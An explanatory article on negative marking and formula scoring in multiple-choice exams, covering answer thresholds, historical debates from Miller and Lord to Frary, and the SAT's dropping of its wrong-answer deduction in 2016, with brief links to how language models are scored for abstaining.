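# Negative marking, formula scoring and certainty-based marking in examinations

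## How a marking rule decides when guessing pays

Negative marking subtracts marks for wrong answers in an examination. Examiners use it mostly with multiple-choice questions, where a candidate who knows nothing can still pick the right option by luck. The usual alternative, *number-right scoring*, counts the correct answers and gives zero for wrong answers and blanks, so nobody has a reason to leave a question blank. The best-known form of negative marking is *formula scoring*, or the correction for guessing. It takes off 1/(k-1) of a mark for each wrong answer to a question with k options, which is a third of a mark with four options and a quarter with five. Some examiners instead give a little credit for answering "don't know". Others use *certainty-based marking*, in which candidates state how sure they are, and this sets both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong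 one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several national examinations that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine and, in earlier years, the American SAT and GRE. The paper is about language models, computer systems that generate text, which developers test with question sets much like examinations. In all these settings, the same short calculation shows whether it is better to answer or leave a blank.

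### The expected mark and the answer threshold

A candidate faces a question with four options. She is 40% sure the answer is B and thinks each of the other three is less likely. A correct answer earns 1 mark. Her *expected mark* is the average she would get over many questions where she was in the same position.

Suppose a candidate thinks answer B has a 0.4 probability of being correct. A blank scores 0, so she should answer if she expects to score more than that. Under number-right scoring, a correct answer earns 1 mark and an error loses nothing, so she expects 0.4 and should answer. Under formula scoring, an error loses 1/3 of a mark, so she expects 0.4 - 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and should still answer. If an error loses a full mark, she expects 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 and should leave the question blank, even though her knowledge is the same in all three cases.

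To generalise, let p be the probability that the answer is right and L the penalty, the marks lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1. The expected mark is p - L(1-p). Answering and leaving a blank are equally good when

p - L(1-p) = 0, that is, when p(1+L) = L.

The solution, t = L/(1+L), is the *answer threshold*. A candidate who wants the highest expected mark should answer when her probability of being right is above t and otherwise leave the question blank.

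| Penalty L | Answer threshold t | Expected mark if 40% sure | Better choice if 40% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | Answer |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.25 | Answer |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.20 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | -0.20 | Blank |
| 3 | 75% | -1.40 | Blank |
| 9 | 90% | -5.00 | Blank |

The penalty rises steeply with the threshold, increasing ninefold between 50% and 90%. An examiner who chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty as L = t/(1-t). Kalai and colleagues use this formula in their proposal to state both the threshold and the penalty in the instructions to a language model. They mistakenly pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2. Their formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold, and a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 67%.

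The number of options, k, is not in the threshold formula and matters only because it determines how often a blind guess succeeds. Formula scoring uses this by setting the penalty L at 1/(k-1), which makes the threshold 1/k, the success rate of someone who picks at random. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988), a teaching text from the American National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the example of a candidate who knows nothing and guesses at all 40 questions of a four-option test. The candidate can expect 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 10 - 30/3 = 0.

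Few candidates are in that position on every question. More often they have *partial knowledge*, enough to rule out some options or favour one, but not enough to be sure. A medical student may not know which of four drugs treats a condition but know that one is an antibiotic and cannot be right. If she rules it out and guesses among the other three, her chance of success rises to one in three, above the threshold of one in four, and her expected mark is 1/3 - 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In Frary's example, a candidate who can do this on 15 questions gains 1⅔ marks on average by guessing at all of them. The gain grows quickly as more options are ruled out. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, calculate that a guess is worth 3/8 of a mark on average to a student who has narrowed five options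 to two.

Formula scoring removes the expected gain from blind guessing but leaves most of the gain from informed guessing. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, an analysis of test-taking as a decision problem, states that for a candidate who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as omitting. Yet the instructions on such tests typically discourage guessing. A candidate who follows them strictly, and omits every question on which she has only partial knowledge, lowers her expected score.

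### Paying for blanks instead of charging for errors

An examiner can set the same threshold without deducting marks by rewarding blanks instead. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a blank r, the expected mark from answering is p, so answering beats leaving a blank when p is above r. Setting r equal to t gives the same threshold as the penalty rule.

The two rules also rank any given set of answer sheets identically, because one is a linear rescaling of the other. Adding L to each question's mark under the penalty rule and dividing by 1+L gives its mark under the reward rule. A right answer stays at 1, a wrong one goes from -L to 0, and a blank goes from 0 to L/(1+L), which is t. So a penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a reward of 1/4 of a mark for each blank, and a penalty of 1 to a reward of 1/2.

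Frary gives the example of a candidate with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a 50-question paper with five options per question, whose formula score is 25 - 12/4 = 22. If the examiner instead awards a fifth of a mark for each blank and deducts nothing for wrong answers, the same paper scores 25 + 13/5 = 27.6. Converting the formula score gives the same total, (22 + 50 × 1/4) ÷ 1¼ = 27.6. The same linear conversion applies to every candidate, so both rules rank the candidates in the same order.

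### Asking for the confidence itself

Any single penalty only separates answers above the threshold from those below it. With a penalty of 1, a candidate who is 51% sure of an option and one who is certain of it will both mark it, and the examiner cannot tell them apart. The same limitation applies to language models, which developers sometimes train by rewarding correct answers, giving nothing for *abstention* (a model's "I don't know", the counterpart of a candidate's omission) and deducting a fixed amount for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty then trains the model for only one threshold.

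Finer information requires asking candidates how sure they are, and the marking rule must then reward honest answers. Some rules reward exaggeration instead. Suppose candidates state a confidence q, gain q marks if right and lose q if wrong. A candidate who is 60% sure expects 0.6q - 0.4q = 0.2q marks, which is largest when she claims to be 100% sure. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a candidate expects the highest score by reporting her true confidence, here 60%. Logarithmic and quadratic formulas have this property. *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) describes decision analysis exams in which students assign a probability to every option and expect the highest score by reporting their true beliefs.

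### Why candidates depart from the threshold

A candidate should use the threshold to decide whether to guess if she knows her own p and cares only about her expected mark. Real candidates often do not meet both conditions.

The first condition is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated candidate is right on 80% of the answers she gives at 80% confidence. An overconfident one might feel 60% sure on questions where he is right 40% of the time. With a penalty of 1, he answers expecting to gain 0.2 of a mark per question but loses 0.2 on average. Underconfidence also loses marks, though less visibly. Under formula scoring with four options, a candidate who feels 20% sure but would be right 40% of the time leaves a blank and forgoes an average of 0.2 of a mark per question. Frary cites several studies in which candidates who went back to questions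 they had omitted did better than chance, though other research he lists found no advantage. In a reverse case he describes, a candidate with a firm misconception strikes out the right answer, guesses among the rest as the instructions recommend, and is certain to lose marks. A more timid candidate with the same misconception would have left the question blank and lost nothing.

A *risk-averse* candidate prefers a certain zero to a gamble with a somewhat better average, and so, according to Vanderoost and colleagues, leaves questions blank even when guessing would bring a positive expected score. *Shut Up And Guess*, an internet forum post, describes a student who objected on moral grounds to guessing at fifty-fifty questions but later guessed freely in an examination without a penalty. The post's author suspected that the student had really been afraid of losing points, and estimated the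 chance of a net loss from thirty guesses under the earlier rule at just over 2%. This is only one anecdote about a friend, but it shows how a preference for safety can lead candidates to avoid guessing even when it is very unlikely to lower their score.

Such caution can also be sensible. If wrong answers lose marks, another guess can only hurt a candidate who already has exactly the pass mark and just wants to pass. A candidate who is one mark short with one question left should answer it, however little he knows. Frary's self-test illustrates this second case with someone who needs a score well above what his ability would predict, and who should therefore guess at every opportunity.

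Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2013), in *Do Students Behave Rationally in Multiple Choice Tests?*, showed that penalties for wrong answers and rewards for blanks call for the same strategy only if candidates are indifferent to risk. A guess swings the total by 1⅓ marks under a penalty of 1/3 but by 1 mark under the matching reward, so the penalty is the larger gamble unless the examiner rescales the totals. Candidates might also behave differently under the two rules because they dislike the word "penalty" or the sight of a minus sign. To separate these explanations, Espinosa and Gardeazabal ran a field experiment with three scoring rules. Two were equivalent but worded differently, and the third had the same wording as one of these but different stakes. They attributed the differences in behaviour to risk aversion and not to wording. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*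 reports effects of wording in three experiments, but its participants were saying how certain they would need to be in imaginary tests, so the field experiment is the better guide to what students do in real ones.

The effect of general boldness in an ordinary examination is less clear. Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, compared medical students' questionnaire answers with their results in two examinations in Porto, each with 100 true/false questions under formula scoring. With two options, the penalty is a full mark and the threshold is 50%, so answering never lowers the expected score of a student who picks the likelier option. The students still left more than a third of the questions blank, about 37 in immunology and 36 in microbiology. Their general attitude to risk was not associated with the number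 of blanks in either examination.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. Among the 172 students who had taken immunology, each extra point on the risk scale was associated with 0.42 fewer blanks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 fewer to 0.19 more. A ten-point difference on the scale could therefore go with anything from about ten fewer blanks to two more.

### Two aims that can pull apart

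Leite-Mendes and colleagues say formula scoring is meant to measure knowledge more accurately and to encourage candidates to recognise what they do not know. The same two purposes recur wherever examiners subtract marks or credit a "don't know". Recognising what one does not know is an important habit for a future doctor, and number-right scoring does nothing to encourage it, since nearly all candidates answer nearly every question.

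A marking rule can affect both the reliability and the validity of a test. *Reliability* is how consistently a test would rank the same people if they took it again. Luck reduces it. Two candidates who guess blindly at 40 four-option questions could easily score 7 and 13, and their ranking might reverse on a second attempt. *Validity* is how well a score measures what the test is meant to measure. If bold students outscore timid ones who know just as much pharmacology, the pharmacology paper is partly a test of boldness. A penalty that deters blind guessing should improve reliability, but it also makes the score depend on candidates' willingness to answer, which can reduce validity.

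Under formula scoring, two candidates who know the same amount can get different marks. If both are 40% sure of their answer to each of the same 50 four-option questions, one who answers them all can expect 10 marks, while one who leaves them all blank gets none. An examiner who wants to measure knowledge has to count that difference as error.

If the penalty rises to a full mark, the candidate who answers the 50 questions can expect to lose 10 marks. An examiner who wants to teach caution will think this right, because the candidate should have seen that he did not know enough. But the cautious candidate, who leaves the questions blank, hands in the same paper as someone who knew nothing about them, so her partial knowledge is not recorded. A low threshold for answering keeps that knowledge in the score but gives candidates little practice in leaving questions blank.

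The aim of reducing measurement error does not determine the size of the penalty either. According to Vanderoost and colleagues, Espinosa and Gardeazabal accept that negative marking disadvantages risk-averse students, but think the reduction in measurement error justifies this disadvantage and argue for a higher penalty than the usual one.

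## The correction for guessing and the dispute over its value

The usual deduction of 1/(k-1) of a mark for a wrong answer began as a response to complaints about multiple-choice tests. As these tests spread in the United States, Frary writes, critics objected that candidates could get questions right by guessing, and many educators regarded marks gained this way as ill-gotten. Scores also looked too high compared with those on similar tests where people had to write the answers themselves. Subtracting a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer brought scores down to a more familiar level, and testers called this the correction for guessing.

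Some of the early debate concerned intelligence tests. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, the American army's testing programme in the First World War significantly boosted testing in the country. One of the army's tests, the Army Alpha, became the forerunner of many others. Its scorers subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones on questions with two options, but counted only the right answers on questions with more.

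In *Formulas for Scoring Tests*, Miller (1925) objected to this inconsistency. One part of the Army Alpha had 40 questions with four options each. A candidate who left four blank and answered nine of the other 36 correctly did exactly as well as blind guessing would on average, yet the official rules gave him nine points. Miller calculated that someone who marked three parts of the test at random could expect about 25 points, the lowest score for a grade of C-. On another intelligence test, random marking gave an expected score of 32, which the published norms equated with a mental age of 8.6 years.

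### Deriving the formula

The correction follows from a simple assumption, that a candidate either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly among all the options. Suppose he knows K answers and guesses at G other questions, each with k options. On average he gets G/k of the guesses right and the remaining G(k-1)/k wrong. The examiner cannot tell the lucky answers from the known ones, but can count the wrong ones. For every k-1 wrong answers there should be one lucky right answer, so the number of lucky answers is about W/(k-1), where W is the number of wrong answers. Taking these away from R, the number of right answers, leaves an estimate of what the candidate knows:

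K = R - W/(k-1).

The correction assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess. Frary gives the example of a candidate with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a 50-question paper. With five options per question, 12 wrong answers suggest 15 blind guesses, of which three succeeded, so the examiner removes three marks and the candidate scores 22. If her 12 wrong answers were mistaken beliefs and she made no guesses, she knew 25 answers but still scores 22.

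Miller wrote the same formula in another form and proposed it for any number of options. With two options it becomes R - W, which he described as the universal practice for true/false tests. He saw no reason to correct for chance there and ignore it with three or four options. He also rescored three people's Army Alpha papers. The correction took 4% off the highest total and 16% off the lowest, and he concluded that it separated "the bright" from "the dull" more distinctly, though he acknowledged that the data were meagre.

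### What the correction leaves uncorrected

Frary calls the phrase "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. The deduction cancels only the average gain from blind guessing. If two candidates guess at 40 four-option questions and one gets 13 right and the other gets 7, their corrected scores are still 4 and -4. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual for employers, also notes that on a two-option test zero is the most likely score for someone who guesses throughout, but most guessers will score something else. Its main remedy is to ask more questions.

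If every candidate answers every question, the formula does not change their ranking. The number of wrong answers is then N - R, where N is the number of questions, and the score becomes (kR - N)/(k-1). On a paper of 50 five-option questions, 30 right answers give 25 marks and 31 give 26¼. Each further right answer adds 1¼ marks instead of 1, so the scores spread out.

Miller recognised this in 1925 and said that a plain count of right answers was good enough for ranking people on a single test. He thought the correction mattered when examiners added together scores from different kinds of test. A candidate with 25 right and 25 wrong on a true/false test has done no better than chance, and the formula gives a score of 0. On a vocabulary test where each word has about 50 possible partners, the same 25 right answers come almost entirely from knowledge, and the formula gives about 24½.

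A similar relationship holds even when candidates leave blanks, as long as they would only have guessed blindly at those questions and their luck is average. Frary's candidate could expect 2.6 more right answers from guessing at her 13 blanks, for a number-right score of 27.6. She would get the same total from a reward of a fifth of a mark for each blank, and that total converts to the same formula score of 22. Frary concludes that formula scoring cannot provide basically different information about ability from number-right scoring, because luck accounts for the differences between the two.

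A formula score does not estimate what the candidate would have scored on a test without options. In Frary's example, a candidate who can rule out one option on each of 15 questions gains 1⅔ marks on average by guessing. She might well score nothing on those questions if she had to write the answers herself. The difference comes from partial knowledge, which the original assumption leaves out.

### Early evidence and Lindquist's objection

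Researchers disagreed about the benefits of the correction from the beginning. *Procedures in employment psychology* cites two studies, one by Ruch and Stoddard and the other by Paterson and Langlie, that found right-minus-wrong scores less reliable than a plain count of right answers. It also cites a study by Wood that found them more valid in four out of five examinations with more than 50 questions. Both results can be true because a score can be less consistent and still be a better measure of what the examination is meant to test.

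The same manual describes an alternative by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He dropped the assumption about guessing and chose the deduction that made scores correlate best with an outside measure, such as job performance. The score is R + CW, where C is calculated from the data and is usually negative. This ties the size of the deduction to the test's purpose, but it requires a good outside measure and a new calculation for each test. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, thought that finding the best weights for right answers, wrong answers and sometimes blanks could be too cumbersome in practice.

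Freeman also listed reasons to doubt the original assumption. Candidates have partial knowledge and can rule out options, some favour options in certain positions, and some are more willing to gamble than others. The American test specialist E. F. Lindquist raised a related objection in *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems*, a paper from the 1950s that was not published until 2015 (Lindquist and Hoover, 2015). He objected to the basis of the correction formulas, whose validity depends on an assumption about candidates, and proposed replacing them with a more realistic and empirical approach to scoring.

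### Lord's defence

The best-known defence of formula scoring came from Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the original assumption, that candidates either know the answer or guess at random, "usually totally implausible". He proposed a different assumption under which formula scoring was clearly superior, and published the argument as a journal article in 1975.

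According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (Koball, 1988), Lord assumed that candidates under formula scoring omit only those questions on which they would guess completely at random under number-right scoring. They may use partial knowledge to answer the others. If this is true, a blank and a blind guess have the same expected mark, but a blank always scores zero, while the score for a guess depends on luck.

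The amount of luck is easy to calculate. With k options, a blind guess earns 1 mark with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k-1) with probability (k-1)/k. Its average is zero, so its variance, the average squared distance from zero, is

1/k + (k-1)/k × 1/(k-1)² = 1/(k-1).

With five options and a penalty of 1/4 mark for a wrong answer, the score from one blind guess has a variance of 1/4. The variances of independent guesses add up, so 20 guesses have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 marks. About one candidate in five would gain 2.5 marks or more, and about one in five would lose at least that much. These differences disappear if all the candidates leave the questions blank.

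Whether 2.2 marks matters depends on the rest of the examination. Suppose every candidate has 20 such questions on a paper of 100, and that when all candidates leave those 20 blank, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.90, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between candidates. Blind guessing raises the variance from 100 to 105 and lowers the reliability to 90/105, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.50 between the scores and later grades would fall to 0.49.

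That loss looks small, but it is equivalent to cutting the formula-scored paper from 100 questions to 67. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, had already shown this contrast in a restricted case. Abandoning formula scoring generally reduced validity only slightly when the loss was expressed as a correlation, but the loss was not necessarily small when expressed as a reduction in test length. The benefit of formula scoring also varies between candidates, because someone who can answer nearly everything has few blind guesses to avoid. Lord (1974), in *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores*, derived a way to compare the precision of the two scores at any level of ability.

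All of this depends on candidates leaving the right questions blank. On average, they score lower if they omit questions on which they have partial knowledge. The table below shows how omitting 20 five-option questions affects a candidate's score, depending on how often she would have been right.

| Success rate if she answered | Average marks lost by omitting | Standard deviation from luck if she answered |
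|---|---|---|
| 20% (blind guessing) | 0 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 5 | 2.7 |

At a success rate of 30%, only ten percentage points above chance, the average loss from omitting questions is already about as large as the effect of luck that the candidate avoids. Luck tends to even out over several examinations, but a cautious candidate who omits too much loses marks in all of them.

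### Testing which questions candidates omit

Lord called for empirical studies of his assumption, and several researchers did them. The most direct method is to give a test under formula scoring, then ask the same candidates to answer the questions they left blank. If Lord was right, they should do no better than chance. Lawrence Cross and Frary made this kind of comparison with a single group in 1977 and found that candidates did better than chance on the omitted questions. The marks they had given up were related to their personalities. In the same year, Rowley and Traub reported data suggesting that candidates who believed they knew nothing about a question could still beat chance on it. Frary summarises both studies in his module.

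When medical students in Maastricht later had to replace their "don't know" answers on two true/false tests, their results on those questions were also better than random guessing would give, by 4.5% and 5.9%, according to *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999).

With this method, candidates see the omitted questions twice. Some may do better the second time because they have had more time to think, so the result may overstate what they would have scored by answering the first time. Researchers can avoid this by giving the test to two similar groups, one with formula-scoring instructions and the other told to answer everything, and then applying the formula to both. If the extra answers in the second group are only blind guesses, the two groups' average formula scores should match.

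Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, compared the two sets of instructions using material from the SAT's verbal section, a College Board chemistry test and the Graduate Management Admission Test, and found the formula scores directly comparable. In a 1984 article based on two comparisons of large, equivalent groups, they concluded that there was no reason to believe candidates would have done better than chance on the questions they omitted.

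This is the best evidence for Lord, but Mark Albanese questioned it in a 1986 reanalysis. He raised concerns about the use of volunteers and contamination between the two conditions. He also estimated that success on the omitted questions was above chance in one phase of the study, contrary to Angoff and Schrader's conclusion.

In *Does Guessing Really Help?*, Angoff (1987) used a form of the SAT's verbal test with three parallel half-hour sections and two samples of students. For each student, he took the number of questions attempted in one section, the formula score in another and an approximate measure of ability from the third. Among students of similar ability, the number of questions attempted had almost no correlation with the formula score. He concluded that formula scoring does not disadvantage students who are less willing to guess.

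This conclusion is too strong. A student who omits too many questions in one section probably does so in the others, so the measure of ability may be too low for cautious students. Comparing students with the same measured ability would then hide some of the disadvantage that Angoff was looking for.

An average result near chance can also hide large differences between people. If half the candidates would get 30% of their omitted five-option questions right, and the other half, who have misconceptions, would get only 10% right, the overall success rate would be 20%, as Lord's assumption predicts. Under formula scoring, a candidate from the first half would lose an average of 2.5 marks by leaving 20 questions blank, while one from the second half would save 2.5. Omitting the questions would therefore put the two candidates five marks closer together than answering them, or even reverse their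 order, without changing the group average.

In her Virginia Tech dissertation, supervised by Cross with Frary on the committee, Koball examined this possibility. She combined the designs of several earlier studies and added deliberately obscure questions and questions about candidates' attitudes and strategies. She also investigated whether misinformation could offset the effect of inappropriate omissions. Because of the results of her main test, she went on to study the tendency to omit, including how it related to the difficulty of the questions.

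These studies make it unlikely that candidates omit only the questions on which they would guess blindly, but it is less clear how many marks they lose by omitting others. The Maastricht figures suggest a modest advantage over chance on the omitted questions, and the comparisons of large groups suggest that the average effect on admissions tests was close to zero. Neither result rules out a substantial loss for a minority of cautious candidates.

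### From "do not guess" to "guess if you can eliminate an option"

Instructions also affect which questions candidates leave blank. Frary writes that for years after formula scoring was introduced, examiners commonly told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. Candidates who followed this advice could expect lower marks than equally knowledgeable candidates who ignored it. A candidate who can rule out two of five options on 24 questions, and then guesses among the remaining three, can expect eight right and 16 wrong, for a gain of 8 - 16/4 = 4 marks. A candidate with the same knowledge who leaves those questions blank gets nothing for them.

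Frederick Davis, a specialist in educational measurement, made this objection in 1967. He proposed new instructions telling candidates to answer even when unsure, especially if they could eliminate an option or had "a hunch or feeling" about the right one, and to omit a question only if they would otherwise "guess wildly among all of the choices given". According to Frary, by 1988 almost all instructions for formula scoring encouraged guessing after eliminating an option.

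The change made the rules fairer to candidates who obeyed them and brought the rules closer to Lord's assumption. If all candidates followed Davis's instructions perfectly, they would leave blank only the questions on which they could do no better than guess blindly. The old wording told candidates to leave out the questions on which partial knowledge could earn them marks.

An experiment from before this change shows that instructions can affect students' behaviour. Miller and Swineford (1952), in *Effects of Directions Regarding Guessing on Item Statistics*, gave a 100-question vocabulary test to 801 first-year students at the American naval academy in Annapolis. Eighty of the words were of ordinary difficulty, ten were extremely hard and ten did not exist. They warned a third of the students against guessing, encouraged a third to guess and told the rest nothing about it. The warning had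 the clearest effect on how many questions students attempted. Those told nothing behaved much like those encouraged to guess, which suggests that most of these students were willing to guess unless told not to.

The invented words are informative because nobody could have partial knowledge of them. Students responded to the extremely hard words in the same way. Including these 20 questions lowered the test's reliability, as one would expect from Lord's later argument if answers to them were mostly luck. The tendency to guess was almost unrelated to vocabulary, so a warning that held back some students more than others would have affected scores for reasons that had little to do with what the test measured.

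Better wording cannot remove this problem entirely. Candidates still have to judge whether they know enough to eliminate an option, and timid or uncertain ones may decide they do not. Frary cites survey research confirming that some candidates wrongly believe random guessing is likely to lower their formula score. He recommends encouraging them to guess when they can eliminate even one option, and teaching others how to use what they know to eliminate options. *To Guess or Not to Guess* goes further, saying that adequate instructions are very hard to write for candidates who are not fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score. On this view, even the advice to use partial knowledge is problematic, though it generally helps.

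Time is another source of unfairness. Frary points out that some candidates may agonise over whether they know enough to justify a guess, while others decide quickly. If the slower ones don't reach the end of the paper, they lose the chance to earn marks there, and the examination fails to measure what they know about the topics in the last questions.

### Small benefits and small harms

Frary concluded in 1988 that studies had generally found both the benefits and the harms of formula scoring to be minimal. He suggested that candidates who know something about most of the questions do little blind guessing anyway, and that when candidates ignore the instruction not to guess blindly, their scores contain as much luck as before. In a 1982 computer simulation, he had found no discernible gain in reliability or validity from formula scoring on tests of moderate difficulty without time pressure.

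He was still certain that inappropriate omissions harmed some candidates, and that any case for formula scoring had to take this into account. He therefore considered formula scoring generally unsuitable for classroom tests and most professional licensing examinations. The main exceptions were tests with severe time limits, where candidates might otherwise fill in the last questions at random, and very difficult tests with low pass marks. Even for these, he wanted evidence of a meaningful improvement in reliability or validity before examiners adopted it.

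In an ETS report, *Are We Correct for Guessing in the Wrong Direction?*, Wainer (1981) argued that traditional corrections tend to penalise the candidate and explored a compromise. *To Guess or Not to Guess* endorses number-right scoring because it discourages blanks and depends less on candidates' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

In a later theoretical model, summarised by the Paris School of Economics, number-right and formula scoring estimate ability with similar measurement errors. The best mark for a blank is positive when the test has few questions, because this discourages candidates from answering when they are unsure, and negative when it has many, because the examiner then learns more by getting everyone to answer.

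## The SAT's deduction for wrong answers and its removal in 2016

The SAT, a US college admissions test, had a correction for guessing from December 1953 to January 2016. A wrong answer to a question with five options, the usual number, lost a quarter of a mark, so the answer threshold was 20%. In the later years of this period, students also had to write in their own answers to some mathematics questions. Wrong answers to these lost nothing because there were no options to guess among.

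### Why the College Board began subtracting marks

*The College Board Admissions Testing Program* (Angoff, 1971) explains why the College Board, which owns the SAT, did not score the test by simply counting right answers. Honest instructions would then have had to tell candidates to guess, and some people thought it educationally unsound, even morally improper, to encourage students to guess at questions they knew little or nothing about. Instructions that did not mention guessing would have been unfair, because students who were more inclined to guess would have scored higher.

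Swineford and Miller, who had studied how instructions affect guessing, supported this reasoning in 1953. They preferred formula scoring even when the instructions were written for scoring by the number of right answers. The College Board accepted that the advantage from guessing might be small or rare, but it thought competition for college places was too strong to allow even that.

The testers then wrote directions to discourage only "strictly random guessing". They printed advice on the back cover of the test book and in a booklet that candidates could read well in advance, along with a complete practice test.

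The new rule also gave a score below zero to anyone with more than four times as many wrong answers as right ones. By the late 1960s the verbal part of the SAT had 90 questions and the mathematical part 60, so the lowest possible scores were about -22 and -15. According to Angoff, almost nobody scored below -10. A 1968 study by Boldt found that differences between negative scores reflected real differences between candidates, so the College Board kept those scores distinct when it converted scores to its reporting scale of 200 to 800.

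The College Board worked hard in 1953 to keep the scale's meaning the same, and Angoff reports that the new rule caused no distortion. In 1981, Angoff and Schrader of the Educational Testing Service studied the opposite change, a return to counting right answers, and concluded that changing the instructions would not seriously disturb the continuity of the scale. More than thirty years before it dropped the deduction, the College Board therefore had some evidence that it could do so without changing the rest of the test.

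### The announcement of March 2014

David Coleman, the College Board's president, announced a redesigned SAT in Austin, Texas, on 5 March 2014. The new test would drop the deduction and give marks for right answers only, which the College Board called a "simpler, more transparent model". The College Board encouraged students to choose the best answer they could to every question, advice that its testers had been unwilling to give in the 1950s.

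Coleman called this perhaps the most important change for students (Adams, 2014, *College Board Outlines SAT Redesign*). When the College Board published draft specifications in April, it said it wanted to remove "extraneous test-taking strategies" (Adams, 2014, *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs*). The rest of the redesign had the same aim. Coleman said the test should offer "worthy challenges, not artificial obstacles" (Associated Press, 2014), and he announced free practice materials from Khan Academy, an online teaching organisation, to reduce the advantage of expensive tutoring.

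Some observers saw a commercial motive. The redesigned SAT would have an optional essay and no deduction for wrong answers, like its main rival, the ACT. About 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 had taken the ACT, compared with 1.7 million who had taken the SAT. "These are all things the ACT has done for decades," Seppy Basili of the test-preparation company Kaplan said of the changes in The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT*. Joseph Soares, a sociologist who had studied admissions tests, called the redesign a public-relations manoeuvre to defend the SAT against the ACT and against colleges that had stopped requiring either test, according to Adams (2014) in *SAT Makeover Aims to Better Reflect Classroom Learning*.

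The College Board could have wanted both a simpler test and more customers, and the timing fits either motive. The SAT later overtook the ACT. In a reply to the writer Paul Tough, the College Board attributed this to Michigan, Colorado and Illinois, which had given the ACT to all their students before switching to the SAT. It said the states had chosen the SAT mainly for its closer match to their school standards, lower price, better reporting tools, and service. This is the organisation's own account, but nothing in it suggests that the scoring rule by itself won much business.

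The College Board also dropped the deduction from some of its other tests. It removed it in 2011 from the Advanced Placement examinations, which cover college-level courses taught in schools. The preliminary versions of the SAT for younger students followed in autumn 2015, and the SAT itself in March 2016, when the redesigned test was first given.

### A penalty for errors, not for guessing

Newspapers commonly called the deduction a "guessing penalty". Ben Orlin, a mathematics teacher, explained what was wrong with the phrase in an essay on his blog, Math with Bad Drawings. An answer sheet shows which answers are right, but not whether the student reached them by logic or by luck. A student who worked carefully through a problem but slipped at the end therefore lost a quarter of a mark, while one who guessed correctly lost nothing. Orlin thought the old rule was meant to neutralise guessing,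 not to punish it.

The rule was easy to misunderstand in other ways. The quarter of a point came off the raw mark, before conversion to the reporting scale, but the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* described it as coming off a student's final score.

Orlin had first written an essay attacking the College Board's decision. In his example, two equally able but slow students finish the first ten questions of a 20-question section with a few seconds left. One starts on question 11, while the other fills in random answers to questions 11 to 20. The second student could expect to gain nothing from guessing under the old rule but two marks under the new one, a 20% improvement over someone who knew as much. The redesigned test has four options per question, which would raise the expected gain to two and a half marks.

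The College Board said it wanted to remove this kind of trick, but Orlin thought the new rule made the trick more rewarding. This is one of the few cases in which Frary saw a possible use for formula scoring.

Orlin changed his mind because of how students behaved. A student could get a good score on the old SAT by answering about two-thirds of the questions carefully and leaving the rest, but hardly anyone did. The typical student, he wrote, answered 24 of every 25 questions. He gives no source for this figure. If it is right, the old rule had little effect on most students' results, because the correction does not change the ranking of candidates who answer everything. Orlin concluded that the College Board was responding sensibly to what students already did, and that a rule that is good in theory is of no use if it confuses test-takers.

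Orlin's conclusion depends on which students leave questions blank. A reader of his essay objected that the deduction had treated the few students with many blanks fairly, while the new rule gave them worse scores than they could get by marking option A for every remaining question. The average number of blanks doesn't show whether there are such students. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and students leave four blank on average. If every student leaves four, each loses about one mark by not guessing. If nine students in ten leave none and the tenth leaves 40, the average is still four, but the tenth student loses about ten marks. Orlin agreed that the distribution mattered, and thought the blanks might almost disappear once students heard about the new rule.

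### Coaching under the old rule and the new one

Supporters of the change thought the old test favoured students who could pay for advice. Education Trust's *What Do the SAT Test Specifications Tell Us* described the old test as often perceived as unfair and open to "gaming and test-prep". Coaching was likely to help with the deduction because most students were used to school tests on which a blank and a wrong answer both scored zero. Orlin pointed out that a family with money could hire a tutor to explain the unfamiliar rule. A student without a tutor might take the deduction as a warning never to guess, and leave questions blank even when she had partial knowledge.

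Critics argued that the new rule rewards students who know that they should answer every question. The table compares what a student gives up on average by leaving 20 questions blank under each rule, assuming she would otherwise guess among the options she has not ruled out.

| What the student knows | Old SAT: five options, 1/4 off for an error | New SAT: four options, nothing off |
|---|---|---|
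| Cannot rule out any option | 0 marks | 5 marks |
| Can rule out one option | 1.25 marks | 6.7 marks |
| Can rule out two options | 3.3 marks | 10 marks |

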